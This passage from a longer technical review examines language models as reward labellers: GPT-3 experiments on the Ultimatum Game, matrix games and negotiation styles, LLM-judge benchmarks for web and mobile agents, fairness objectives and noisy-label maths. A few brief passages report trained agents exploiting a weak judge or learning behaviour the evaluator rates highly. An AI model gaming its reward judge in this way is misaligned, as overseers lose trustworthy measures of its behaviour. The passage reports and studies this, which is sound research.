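The other examples included sets with three "yes" answers or three "no" answers, and even these did little harm. The researchers also tried a good set and a poor set of new explanations, of the kind a user might write, and tried leaving explanations out. They conclude that GPT-3 was quite robust to the wording, and that the quality of the explanations mattered most.

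The reason is probably the same as in the Ultimatum Game. In the original prompt, the explanation for the "yes" example is that Alice repeatedly suggested the same proposal, which is almost word for word the definition of the true reward. So the good explanation for "stubborn" is a rule that a programmer could turn into a reward function in a few lines. Labelling is more useful for styles like "considerate", which have no such rule, but the test of wording did not cover any of these. GPT-3's robustness for a style with a simple definition is weak evidence that it would be robust for a style without one.

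The task description, by contrast, made little difference. Removing it from the Ultimatum Game prompt raised labelling accuracy by 8 points when the prompt included one example with an explanation, and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points when the prompt included ten examples without explanations.

The choice of language model mattered more. The researchers repeated the negotiation experiment with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its labelling accuracy was 15 points lower than GPT-3's, and the agents trained with it were 49 points less accurate, slightly worse than those trained with the supervised model. The procedure therefore depends on a fairly capable language model, since a moderate drop in labelling accuracy can lead to a much larger drop in the agent's accuracy.

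### Social norms and personal styles

Some of these objectives are not social in the sense used in the previous section. A style is just a way of behaving that one user likes, whereas a social norm is a standard that people expect one another to follow, such as dividing a windfall fairly.

Inequity aversion is the clearest norm of the nine. The 30 percent threshold is a milder form of it, in which the Responder tolerates some inequality but punishes a plainly selfish offer. Under the 60 percent threshold, the Responder rejects even an equal split and holds out for the larger share, which few people would call fair. The two thresholds set in dollars combine a norm with a price, since the Responder accepts an unfair offer if the amount is large enough.

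None of the four negotiating styles is a norm. "Competitive" and "push-over" compare the two players' points, but nobody is expected to finish with more or fewer points than their partner. Some styles participants chose in the pilot, such as "polite" and "considerate", are closer to norms.

Punishing an unfair offer also conflicts with three of the four objectives defined earlier. Suppose the Proposer offers 22 cents out of $10. Accepting gives payoffs of $9.78 and $0.22, and rejecting gives both players nothing. Accepting is better for total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality, and rejecting is better only for equality. This game has only one round, so the usual defence of punishment, that it makes people behave better next time, doesn't apply. A designer who wants "fairness" from an agent therefore has to decide whether the word means reaching fair outcomes or punishing unfair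 people.

If the examples leave this open, the label may depend on the language model's own norms. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) describes tests of the norms that models apply when they judge whether a person who helped, or refused to help, deserves a good reputation. The researchers added instructions to the prompt, for instance to take the donor's perspective or to consider what would happen if everyone judged the same way. The effects of these two instructions varied between models. A prompt that produces the intended norm with one model may therefore need rewriting for another.

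### Longer behaviour

Since 2023, much of the research on labelling has moved to computer-use agents, which are language models that operate a browser, a phone or a desktop. A typical task is to find a certain phone on a classifieds site and make an offer for it. These tasks have little to do with fairness, but the labelling step is the same. A language model reads the goal and the record of what the agent did (the trajectory), and judges whether the agent succeeded.

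The records that language models label have become far longer. The sample negotiations in Kwon and colleagues' paper have at most a dozen moves. According to *SeekJudge* (2026), the trajectories of computer-use agents have grown from tens of steps to hundreds, many of which include a screenshot.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve language-model judges with expert labels on 1,302 trajectories of web agents. Two annotators agreed on 89.3 percent of the cases they both labelled. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of about 70 percent, so about three in ten of the trajectories it labelled successful were failures that would have earned a reward in training. Hand-written rules had a higher precision, at 83.8 percent, but missed 44 percent of the real successes.

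Lù and colleagues also asked whether the agent had done anything unnecessary that could cause unintended side effects. When the judge was based on the smaller GPT-4o mini, at most about 7 percent of its warnings were correct. This is a problem for rewarding considerate behaviour, because harm to others often happens while the agent is working and leaves no trace in the final result.

The models in that comparison are now old, but newer ones still struggle with difficult cases. In *OSReward* (2026), the best judge was right on less than 70 percent of a deliberately hard set, and the average judge on 52 percent. Judges do better on easier material. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) checked its judge against 296 trajectories that people had labelled and found it right on about 90 percent, which the researchers considered good enough for training.

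The length of a trajectory is a problem in itself. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that accuracy stayed fairly stable for trajectories below 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than random guessing. Some judges also preferred agents that used tools unnecessarily, or rewarded repeated attempts that could not work. An agent trained on these judgements could learn to add useless steps.

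How well a language model judges behaviour also depends on what it has to look for. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) distinguishes judging the final state from judging the path that led to it. Among the negotiating styles, "competitive" depends only on the final scores, while "stubborn" depends on the whole sequence of proposals, in which the judge has to notice repetitions. Counting repetitions can be hard for a language model. In an experiment from *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), several Qwen2.5 models did badly at saying which of two routes through a grid was better, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1, which could write Python code to do the counting, was right on all 100 test pairs.

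However, giving judges tools helped some models but made open-weight models worse in *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tested eleven judges on recordings with up to 300 screenshots and actions. Some recordings were paired with a request similar to the real one but incompatible with it. The judges also differed drastically in how well they accepted valid trajectories and rejected failed ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found in its training experiments that agents performed better when they learned from better judges.

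### Scores finer than yes or no

*Mosaic* (2026) still uses the yes/no format. Its judge runs at temperature 0 and must reply with only a 1 or a 0, as GPT-3 in effect did. The judge's task is easier than GPT-3's because the prompt includes the correct answer, so it only has to check whether the agent's answer matches.

Many researchers now also use finer scores, which can combine several yes/no answers. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the judge checks each criterion on a list and every satisfied criterion earns a fixed weight. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), the judge compares the agent's trajectory with a reference solution and gives partial credit for partial progress.

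Finer scores matter especially for a popular family of training methods in which only differences within a group count. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a language model to resolve dilemmas between two characters with opposing aims, such as cutting costs and maximising quality. For each dilemma, the model negotiated eight times with a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini decided whether the two sides had reached an agreement and scored the result from 0 to 5. A negotiation that produced no agreement within seven turns scored 0. The training signal for a negotiation with score r was

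(r − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

If all eight negotiations reached an agreement and each agreement earned a flat reward of 1, every score would equal the average, so the signal would be 0 for all eight and the model would learn nothing. If half instead scored 2 and half scored 4, the average would be 3, and the signal would be about +1 for the better half and about −1 for the worse half. The objective was an unusual one, "collective agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It is unclear whether GPT-4o mini can tell a 3 from a 4 on such a scale.

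Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, went further and scored single remarks. Their agents play characters in social situations, each with a private goal. GPT-4o first rates how far the character achieved the goal over the whole conversation (G), then rates how much each remark contributed, from 0 to 1 (A). The reward for the remark is

r = G × A

If G is 8, for example, a remark that contributed 0.5 scores 4. The final reward also includes similar scores for maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge.

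Agents achieved their goals better when GPT-4o labelled each remark after seeing the whole conversation. They scored 7.81 out of 10, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o saw only the conversation up to that point. The lower score was no better than that of agents that had only imitated GPT-4o's conversations. A remark that seems helpful may turn out to be a mistake, which only the rest of the conversation shows. A more detailed scale did not help. Agents trained with ten levels for each remark scored 6.44, and those trained with three scored 6.74.

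GPT-4o was also the main evaluator, so the agents may have just learned to behave in ways that GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues reject this explanation because the gains held up with other evaluators and with human raters. But the human raters recorded a smaller gain. Adding the relationship and knowledge scores raised goal achievement from 7.21 to 7.81 when GPT-4o rated it, but only from 5.80 to 5.89 when people did.

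### The cost of a label

The price of queries still affects how researchers design these experiments. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared three possible judges on 50 conversation samples that people had rated. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but even its scores for style and intentionality each correlated with the human scores at only about 0.35. It was also too expensive to use throughout training, so a model with 3 billion parameters was the judge instead, and some of the trained models exploited it.

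A cheaper approach is to have an expensive model label a fixed set of conversations once, then train a small model on those labels to supply the rewards. Yu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o. Weaker models' labels correlated with GPT-4o's at more than 0.7, so the expensive model may not have been necessary. Another approach is to use a small specialised judge such as *SeekJudge*, which runs on a model with 9 billion parameters. Its developers report that it costs hundreds of times less than a large commercial model. They also report that agents trained on its labels did at least as well as agents trained on hand-written rules, which they believe is a first for this kind of judge.

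Some objectives don't need a label. *EmoDistill* (2026) compares three rewards for negotiating agents: a judge's score for every turn, a judge's score for the whole conversation, and a figure computed from the offers and the final deal. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses only computed economic payoffs, and its agent with 30 billion parameters got better deals than much larger models. If the aim is to get a good price, arithmetic takes less compute than a judge and is harder to exploit. The "competitive" and "push-over" styles could also have had computed rewards, since both compare two numbers that f had already printed, but "considerate" could not.

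## Objectives given by name alone

Users described negotiating styles by giving examples. But total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality are textbook concepts, so Kwon and colleagues expected that a user could name one of these objectives without giving examples. They tested this on four two-player games.

### The matrix-game experiment

The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes and Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, two hunters choose separately between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which each hunter gets 5 if both choose the stag and 2 if both choose the hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 4. The hunters do best by hunting the stag together, but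 one who doubts the other may choose the hare to be safe.

The language model was text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3, at temperature 0. For each game and objective, the researchers built a prompt from four parts:

1. a description of a game between P1 and P2, without its name, that listed the four joint outcomes as options A to D with both players' payoffs
2. a question about the objective, for example which option or options result in the greatest total welfare
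3. the phrase "Let's think step by step", which other researchers had found to improve a model's reasoning
4. the start of a definition, such as "Total welfare is"

GPT-3 completed the definition, reasoned about the outcomes and named the ones that qualified. The researchers had found that the model did better when they presented the outcomes as a multiple-choice question.

GPT-3 labelled all four outcomes at once, rather than one episode at a time as in the negotiation task, because most of the objectives require comparing outcomes. As in the Ultimatum Game, the saved answers served as the reward, here for a DQN agent with four actions, one for each joint outcome. The researchers trained the agent for 500 steps with each of three random seeds.

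They also ran two variations. A baseline prompt named no objective and only asked which options P1 and P2 should select. In a scrambled version of each game, the researchers moved the payoffs to different actions. For Chicken, the two versions looked like this:

| Option | P1's action, P2's action | Regular payoffs | Scrambled payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
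| C | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| D | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

None of the four objectives depends on which actions lead to a payoff. A model that applies the definitions should therefore do equally well on both versions.

Naming the objective raised labelling accuracy over the baseline by 48 points in the regular order and by 36 points in the scrambled order. The overall averages were as follows:

| | Objective named | No objective | True reward |
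|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | 0.61 | 0.19 | |
| Agent accuracy | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The two labelling averages appear to combine both orders, since they differ by 42 points, which is halfway between 48 and 36. Agent accuracy was 100 percent for total welfare and equality and 75 percent for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. It was higher than labelling accuracy because an agent needs only one correct outcome, even if GPT-3 missed the others.

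### A planner with four options

The agent in this experiment chose for both players at once, so it did not face the difficulty that makes the Prisoner's Dilemma hard for its players, where each gains by defecting. It could pick any of the four outcomes, and neither player could defect from its choice. Training two agents that each control one player is a different and harder task.

The agent also had very little to learn, since it had no observations and only four actions, each with a fixed label. It only had to find an action that earned a 1, and agents trained on the true reward always did. Agent accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on GPT-3's answers, and there were only sixteen combinations of game and objective, plus their scrambled versions. Each objective had four games, so one game changes the score by 25 percentage points. A single bad answer could account for the difference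 between 100 percent for equality and 75 percent for Pareto-optimality. Training again with other seeds doesn't add to the sample, because the labels stay the same.

The objectives also overlap heavily in these games. Both drivers swerving in Chicken, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hunting the stag together in Stag Hunt each satisfy all four. An agent that reaches one of these outcomes succeeds whichever objective the user named, so its success doesn't show that GPT-3 could tell the objectives apart. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in *GT-HarmBench*, using 1,535 scenarios based on six games, including these four. Total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and a form of Nash welfare selected the same outcomes in 90 percent of the scenarios, and every disagreement was in Chicken.

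Battle of the Sexes is the exception, since the outcomes that satisfy equality there are exactly the ones that fail the other three objectives. But Kwon and colleagues tuned the prompt on this game, trying different wordings until one gave accurate results, and then kept the same structure for the other games. Battle of the Sexes is therefore not an independent test.

The regular order also allows a shortcut. In Chicken, option A is the outcome that passes all four tests. If the researchers also listed the other games in the usual way, with the cooperative outcome first, a labeller could answer "A" to every question without reading it and be right fifteen times out of sixteen, failing only on equality in Battle of the Sexes. GPT-3 scored much lower, so it didn't do this. The scrambled order is still the better test, because always answering "A" doesn't work there.

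### Comparison with guessing

The accuracy figures are easier to interpret next to the score of a labeller that guesses at random. Kwon and colleagues report this baseline for each objective and observe that GPT-3 did about as badly when the prompt named no objective. The table shows their figures next to the number of correct options in each game. It uses their payoffs for Chicken and the payoffs described earlier for the other games.

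| Objective | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | One option picked at random | Published random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.125 |
| Equality | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Rawlsian fairness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| Pareto-optimality | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.172 |

For total welfare, 7 of the 16 options are correct, so one option picked at random is right 44 percent of the time. A single correct option counts as an accurate label because the researchers accepted any answer that contained no wrong option.

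The published baseline for total welfare, 0.125, looks too low. Three of the four options in Chicken maximise total welfare, so a random pick is right 75 percent of the time in that game. Even if it were wrong in the other three games, its average over the four would be 0.19. The researchers may have meant a different kind of guessing, in which a coin toss decides whether to include each option. That produces one of 16 possible sets, and 7 of them in Chicken contain at least one correct option and no wrong one. Every other game has at least one such set, so the average is at least (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/64, or 0.16, which is still above 0.125. For equality and Rawlsian fairness, the published figures are exactly a quarter of those for a single pick, so the calculation may include an extra division by four.

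A single random pick scores 0.45 on average across the four objectives. GPT-3 scored 0.61, which is 16 points higher, a much smaller lead than its 42 points over the baseline prompt. The comparison with random picking slightly understates GPT-3's performance, because GPT-3 was supposed to name every option that qualified and got no credit if it included a wrong one. The agents trained on GPT-3's labels beat random choice by more. They scored 0.88, while an agent that picks a cell at random would also score 0.45.

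The baseline prompt is also a weak comparison because, judging by the printed examples, it lacked the step-by-step phrase and the start of a definition as well as the objective. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning. Kwon and colleagues report that GPT-3 often invented payoffs and reasoned incoherently in response to the baseline prompt. The prompt also gave it no standard to reason from, since there is no single right answer to what two players "should" select in Chicken.

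GPT-3 may also have relied on memory, since payoff tables like these appear in many textbooks. Scrambling the tables lowered accuracy for most of the objectives, and the researchers suspect that GPT-3 had learned to associate each pair of actions with its usual payoffs.

Finally, they read GPT-3's answers by hand, because its wording varied too much for a simple program to extract the chosen options. A person therefore decided what unclear answers meant. Reading by hand is quick for a few dozen answers, but nobody could do it for a training run with thousands of different episodes.

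### Knowing a definition and applying it

The prompt made GPT-3 define each objective. It defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly. It described Rawlsian fairness as the "maxmin value of the game", which it explained as the least a player could get if the other player maximises their own reward. Kwon and colleagues count this as partly correct. "Maxmin value" is another name for the security level, but GPT-3's explanation doesn't quite fit that either, because the security level assumes that the other player does whatever is worst for the first.

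If GPT-3 had used the security level consistently, it would have been wrong in at least two games. Cautious players both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt they both choose the hare, which guarantees a payoff of 2, while the stag guarantees nothing. Neither outcome satisfies Rawlsian fairness, so agent accuracy could not have been higher than 50 percent. It was 75 percent, so GPT-3 can't have followed its own definition throughout. Agent accuracy was also 75 percent for Pareto-optimality, which GPT-3 had defined correctly. A user who checks only the definition could therefore overestimate or underestimate the agent's accuracy.

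Models from the next two years still had trouble applying simple rules to a payoff table. Herr and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B play Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Like Kwon and colleagues, they didn't name the games, and they called the two actions A and B. They also stated whether each player cared about the common gain or their own. They varied the order of the actions, the payoffs and these preferences in 16 combinations, and ran each 100 times.

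The order in which the prompt mentioned the actions had a large effect, though it should have been irrelevant. In Stag Hunt, GPT-4o chose A in 25 percent of runs when A came first and in 74 percent when B came first. When it had to reason before answering, the figures were 27 and 57 percent. GPT-3.5 instead favored the action mentioned first, and without reasoning it never chose A when B came first. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the biases overall in three of the models but increased them in GPT-4-Turbo. When a game's set-up went against a model's biases, the model's accuracy was 16 to 34 points lower, depending on the model and the game.

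GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o also tended to choose the action that could lead to the largest common gain, even when it wasn't the best choice. Herr and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to the largest payoffs, whereas some earlier researchers had concluded from such choices that language models are cooperative. If Herr and colleagues are right, such a model would often label total welfare correctly for the wrong reason. It would be less reliable on Rawlsian fairness, where the smallest payoff matters.

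Playing a game is different from labelling its outcomes, so these results apply only indirectly to Kwon and colleagues' method. Several studies covered in the survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that GPT-4 and similar models struggled to choose the best action in games of this size. The survey also describes a workaround in which the language model translates the game into a formal description and an ordinary program solves it.

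*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) provides a closer comparison. Its models acted as planners, like Kwon and colleagues' agent, and divided objects among people who valued them differently. In one example, the first person values three objects at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25. The planner may leave some objects unassigned.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs | Objective met |
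|---|---|---|---|
| object 3 | object 1 | 35, 35 | equality |
| object 1 | objects 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | Rawlsian fairness |
| objects 1 and 3 | object 2 | 80, 40 | total welfare |

Here, equality requires throwing away an object and leaves both people worse off than Rawlsian fairness would. People often choose equal divisions anyway. In an earlier experiment, about a third of the human participants proposed the only perfectly equal division in one problem. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro never did.

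GPT-4o and Claude chose equal divisions more often when they were given a list of four or five divisions to choose from. GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60 percent of the time in every problem, and Claude more than 70 percent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never did. Evidently, GPT-4o and Claude would often choose an equal division when shown one but rarely found one by themselves. Judging by the models' explanations, this is probably because they tended to hand out the objects one at a time to whoever valued them highly, which seldom leads to equality.

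Kwon and colleagues' prompt gave GPT-3 a list of this kind, so it had the easier version of the task. A model that can pick the fair outcome from four options may not be able to work out the fairest way to divide a set of books, hats and balls without a list of the possible deals.

Language models often failed to meet a social objective even when told which one to pursue. Hosseini and Khanna told models to act as someone who cared about a particular kind of fairness. When the aim was to minimise inequality, GPT-4o succeeded in about 17 percent of its answers, and the other models did far worse. GPT-4o and Claude did better with Rawlsian fairness, but still succeeded in fewer than half of their answers. The models sometimes misused the definitions or compared numbers incorrectly, and their answers changed with the order in which the prompt listed the objects or people.

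All these models are at least two years old. A 2026 model is unlikely to make mistakes adding pairs of small numbers, so Kwon and colleagues' sixteen questions would probably be easy for it, even in scrambled order. It might still make mistakes on harder divisions. But better arithmetic does not determine which objective a model will use when the user hasn't named one.

### The objective a model chooses by itself

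Many users will ask for a "fair" or "good" outcome without saying which kind they mean. The language model then has to choose an objective, and several groups have studied which one it chooses.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put 20 models in charge of a community of twelve recipients, which were smaller language models of very different ability. The allocator handed out questions and maths problems one at a time. Tasks stood for job opportunities, so a recipient's welfare was the number of tasks it had received. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

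Gini = (sum of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all ordered pairs of recipients) / (2n² × average number of tasks)

Here xⱼ is the number of tasks that recipient j received and n is the number of recipients. The coefficient is 0 if everyone receives equally many tasks and close to 1 if one recipient gets them all. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depended on the length of the answers. The combined score was (1 − Gini) × efficiency. The table shows the best and worst models by combined score, along with three simple rules:

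| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Efficiency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Recipient with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian default, because they gave far more work to some recipients than to others. The table only partly supports this. An allocator designed solely for efficiency could have scored 122, and no model reached 70. Random choice had a better combined score than 15 of the 20 models, and the two single-aim rules beat every model. The models' allocations were very unequal but gained rather little from it, which looks at least partly like poor allocation. Shi and colleagues also found that some of the strongest general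 models relied too much on recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual results.

"Utilitarian" also has an unusual meaning here. Total welfare is the sum of what the recipients get, which in this simulation is tasks. That sum is much the same whoever does the work, apart from extra attempts at failed tasks. Efficiency, as Shi and colleagues define it, measures the community's output, so a model could favour it without favouring total welfare in the usual sense.

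The allocations were also easy to change. Limiting DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to a single sentence lowered its fairness score from 0.59 to 0.45 and raised its efficiency. Adding a threat of penalties for inequality to the prompt raised fairness by 0.08 on average over ten models and lowered efficiency by about 6 points. Promising rewards for equality had a similar effect. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness the most, by 0.23.

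Becquey and colleagues found a similar instability when they estimated how much weight models give to the worst-off. The result depended on where their search began, so they suggest mixing in some random dilemmas to reduce the influence of the first few questions. The models also differed in a disaster-relief scenario, where Llama 3 and Gemma 3 were closer to a total-welfare objective than Llama 4 was.

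Medical decisions gave nearly the opposite result. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested eleven models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics, and all of them favoured justice most often. Qwen3-14B chose justice in 57 percent of the comparisons that included it, and other models did so in up to 70 percent. The models usually interpreted justice as equal distribution, and less often as priority for those in greatest need. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 (perhaps in different versions) appear in both this study and Shi and colleagues' simulation, so the contrast doesn't come only from testing different models. The task is a more likely reason, because seeing productivity figures after every round draws an allocator's attention to output, while a dilemma about patients draws attention to equal treatment.

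Cobben and colleagues tested newer models in the four games that Kwon and colleagues had used. They turned each game into a realistic scenario and had 15 models choose as one of the players. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that maximised total welfare:

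| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma differ widely between models. Misunderstanding probably isn't the cause, because nearly all the models scored 1.00, and none below 0.96, in a control game where the players' interests coincide. Defecting is also what a self-interested player does, so Grok 4.1 Fast may have identified the best outcome for both countries and still advised the minister to look after only one of them. Battle of the Sexes is weaker evidence about values, since two players who both want to maximise total welfare can still fail to meet if they can't communicate.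 Because total welfare and Rawlsian fairness nearly always pick the same outcome in these games, Claude's high scores don't show which it prefers.

A model that scores low in these scenarios may still label well, because a labeller doesn't have to take a side and the prompt can specify which objective to use. The scores are more a reason to be careful with prompts that leave the objective open.

Even the word "fair" can bring out different standards. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether they would accept their own share when four pirates divide a treasure of ten objects. In one example, the model's share is worth $73 to it, out of a total of $236. This share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least a quarter of the total ($59). The researchers gave each model the same questions that 150 people had answered.

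The models were stricter than the people. They usually accepted divisions that were proportional or envy-free (nobody would prefer another pirate's share), but they were much less willing to accept divisions that met only weaker standards. Newer and larger models were no closer to human judgment. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, agreed with the matching human answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4-14B. These percentages don't measure correctness, because people disagreed with one another, especially about mid-sized shares. Training two of the models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the most common answer.

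The standard the models applied also depended on the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models could see only their own share and their own valuations, they mostly checked whether they had received a quarter of the total. When they could see every share, they still checked for a quarter or for envy if asked whether their share was "acceptable", but they mostly looked for the share worth most to them if asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. When the division was envy-free, they reasoned about envy whatever the question. A user who turned these two questions into rewards could therefore be training agents for different objectives without naming either one.

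## What labelling accuracy and agent accuracy measure

Training can miss a user's objective in two ways. The language model may label behaviour wrongly, or the agent may not learn the behaviour that the labels reward. Kwon and colleagues checked for both. Labelling accuracy is the share of the language model's rewards during training that agree with the true reward. Agent accuracy is how often the trained agent meets the objective, again according to the true reward. The table shows the averages for their three tasks, and the accuracy of agents trained on the true reward.

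| Task | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy | Agent accuracy after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The labels were about equally accurate in the Ultimatum Game and the negotiation task, but the agents' accuracy differed by 10 points. The matrix games had by far the least accurate labels, yet their agents were more accurate than the negotiation agents.

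### Why the two measures differ

In the Ultimatum Game, the agent makes a separate decision about every offer. If GPT-3 mislabels an offer of 25 percent, the agent learns the wrong response to that offer, and correct labels for very different offers don't fix this. Agent accuracy is therefore close to labelling accuracy.

In a matrix game, by contrast, one correct outcome is enough, so agent accuracy can be much higher than labelling accuracy.

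The negotiation game is itself hard to learn. Agents trained with GPT-3's labels reached an accuracy of 0.80, which is 95 percent of the 0.84 that agents reached with the true reward. Dividing by 0.84 makes some allowance for the game's difficulty, but 0.84 is not a strict upper limit. When Kwon and colleagues trained agents on the true reward for the competitive style, more negotiations ended without a deal, which gave both sides 0 points and counted as a failure. An agent trained on slightly different labels can score higher than those agents did.

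More accurate labels don't always produce a better agent. GPT-2's labels for the negotiation task were about 24 percentage points more accurate than the supervised model's, but the agents trained with them did slightly worse. Labelling accuracy measures how many labels are wrong, but not which behaviour the wrong labels reward.

### Scoring a partly correct answer

In the matrix games, an answer from GPT-3 scored 0 if it included a wrong option. For answers with no wrong options, Kwon and colleagues write only that they "report the LLM's accuracy". This could mean that these answers got full marks, or that they were scored by the share of the correct options they named.

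For example, in Chicken under total welfare, A, B and C are correct and the crash, D, is wrong. The last column assumes that the agent picks at random among the options that earn a reward.

| GPT-3 names | Score with full marks | Score with partial credit | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | always |
| only A | 1 | 1/3 | always |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | half the time |
| all four | 0 | 0 | three times in four |
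| only D | 0 | 0 | never |

An answer that names only A misses two correct outcomes, but an agent trained on it still succeeds every time. If an answer names all four outcomes, it scores 0 and gives the agent nothing to learn from, but an agent that chooses at random still succeeds three times in four.

The random baselines that Kwon and colleagues published suggest that an answer earned partial credit if it named some of the correct options and no wrong ones. If a coin toss decides whether to name each of the four options, and k of them are correct, the answer avoids all the wrong ones with probability (1/2)^(4−k) and then includes half of the correct ones on average. The expected score is (1/2)^(5−k), which is 1/16, 1/8 or 1/4 for one, two or three correct options. With the usual payoffs, the four games have 2, 1, 3 and 1 correct options for total welfare, so the average score is 0.125,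 which matches the published baseline. The same calculation gives the other three baselines (0.125, 0.078 and 0.172). They would be too low only if naming one correct option earned full marks.

Partial credit also increases GPT-3's lead over random guessing, from 16 percentage points under full marks to 36. GPT-3 scores 0.61 with partial credit, while picking one option at random scores 0.25 on average. That average doesn't depend on how many options are correct, because with more correct options a guess is more likely to be right but earns proportionally less credit.

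A more common measure would score the label of each outcome separately. Naming only A would then be 50 percent accurate, because it labels B and C wrongly, while naming all four would be 75 percent accurate, because only D is wrong. The more accurate labeller would train the worse agent, because the agent doesn't need B or C, but wrongly labelling D "yes" can lead it into the crash.

### Random errors

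Some errors do little harm because they cancel out. Suppose that every time the language model labels an outcome, it gives the opposite of the right answer with probability e. If the true reward r is 1, the label is 1 with probability 1 − e. If r is 0, the label is 1 with probability e. One formula covers both cases:

expected label = e + (1 − 2e)r

When e is 0.2, good behaviour earns 0.8 on average and bad behaviour earns 0.2. The gap is smaller than before, but good behaviour still earns more as long as e is below one half. An agent that tries each option often enough can therefore reach an accuracy of 1.00 with labels that are 80 percent accurate. When e is one half, the labels carry no information, and above that the agent learns to do the opposite of what the user wants.

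Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give a version for labellers that err more in one direction than the other. If the labeller wrongly approves a share a of bad behaviour and wrongly rejects a share b of good behaviour, then

expected label = a + (1 − a − b)r

The factor 1 − a − b is called Youden's index, or J. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how J affects a common method for training language models. Training moves the model towards the right answers if J is above 0 and towards the wrong ones if J is below 0.

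Experiments partly confirm this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from about 76 to 72 percent. But a different model collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although J was still 0.4. A positive J evidently doesn't guarantee success in a training run of limited length.

### Errors that repeat

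The formula assumes a new chance of error each time the agent receives a reward. But in the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, the rewards were GPT-3's saved answers, so the agent received the same wrong reward every time it reached a mislabelled outcome.

Under Rawlsian fairness, only A is correct in Chicken. If a random quarter of the labels are wrong at each training step, A receives an average reward of 0.75 and every other outcome receives 0.25, so the agent learns to choose A. If GPT-3 instead labels each outcome only once and wrongly approves D, a quarter of the labels are still wrong, but A and D both receive a reward of 1 at every step. The agent then has no reason to prefer A, however long it trains.

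The Ultimatum Game results suggest that GPT-3's errors repeated in this way. The agents trained with its labels scored 0.90, almost exactly the accuracy of the labels. If the errors had been random, the agents should have come close to the perfect score they reached with the true reward.

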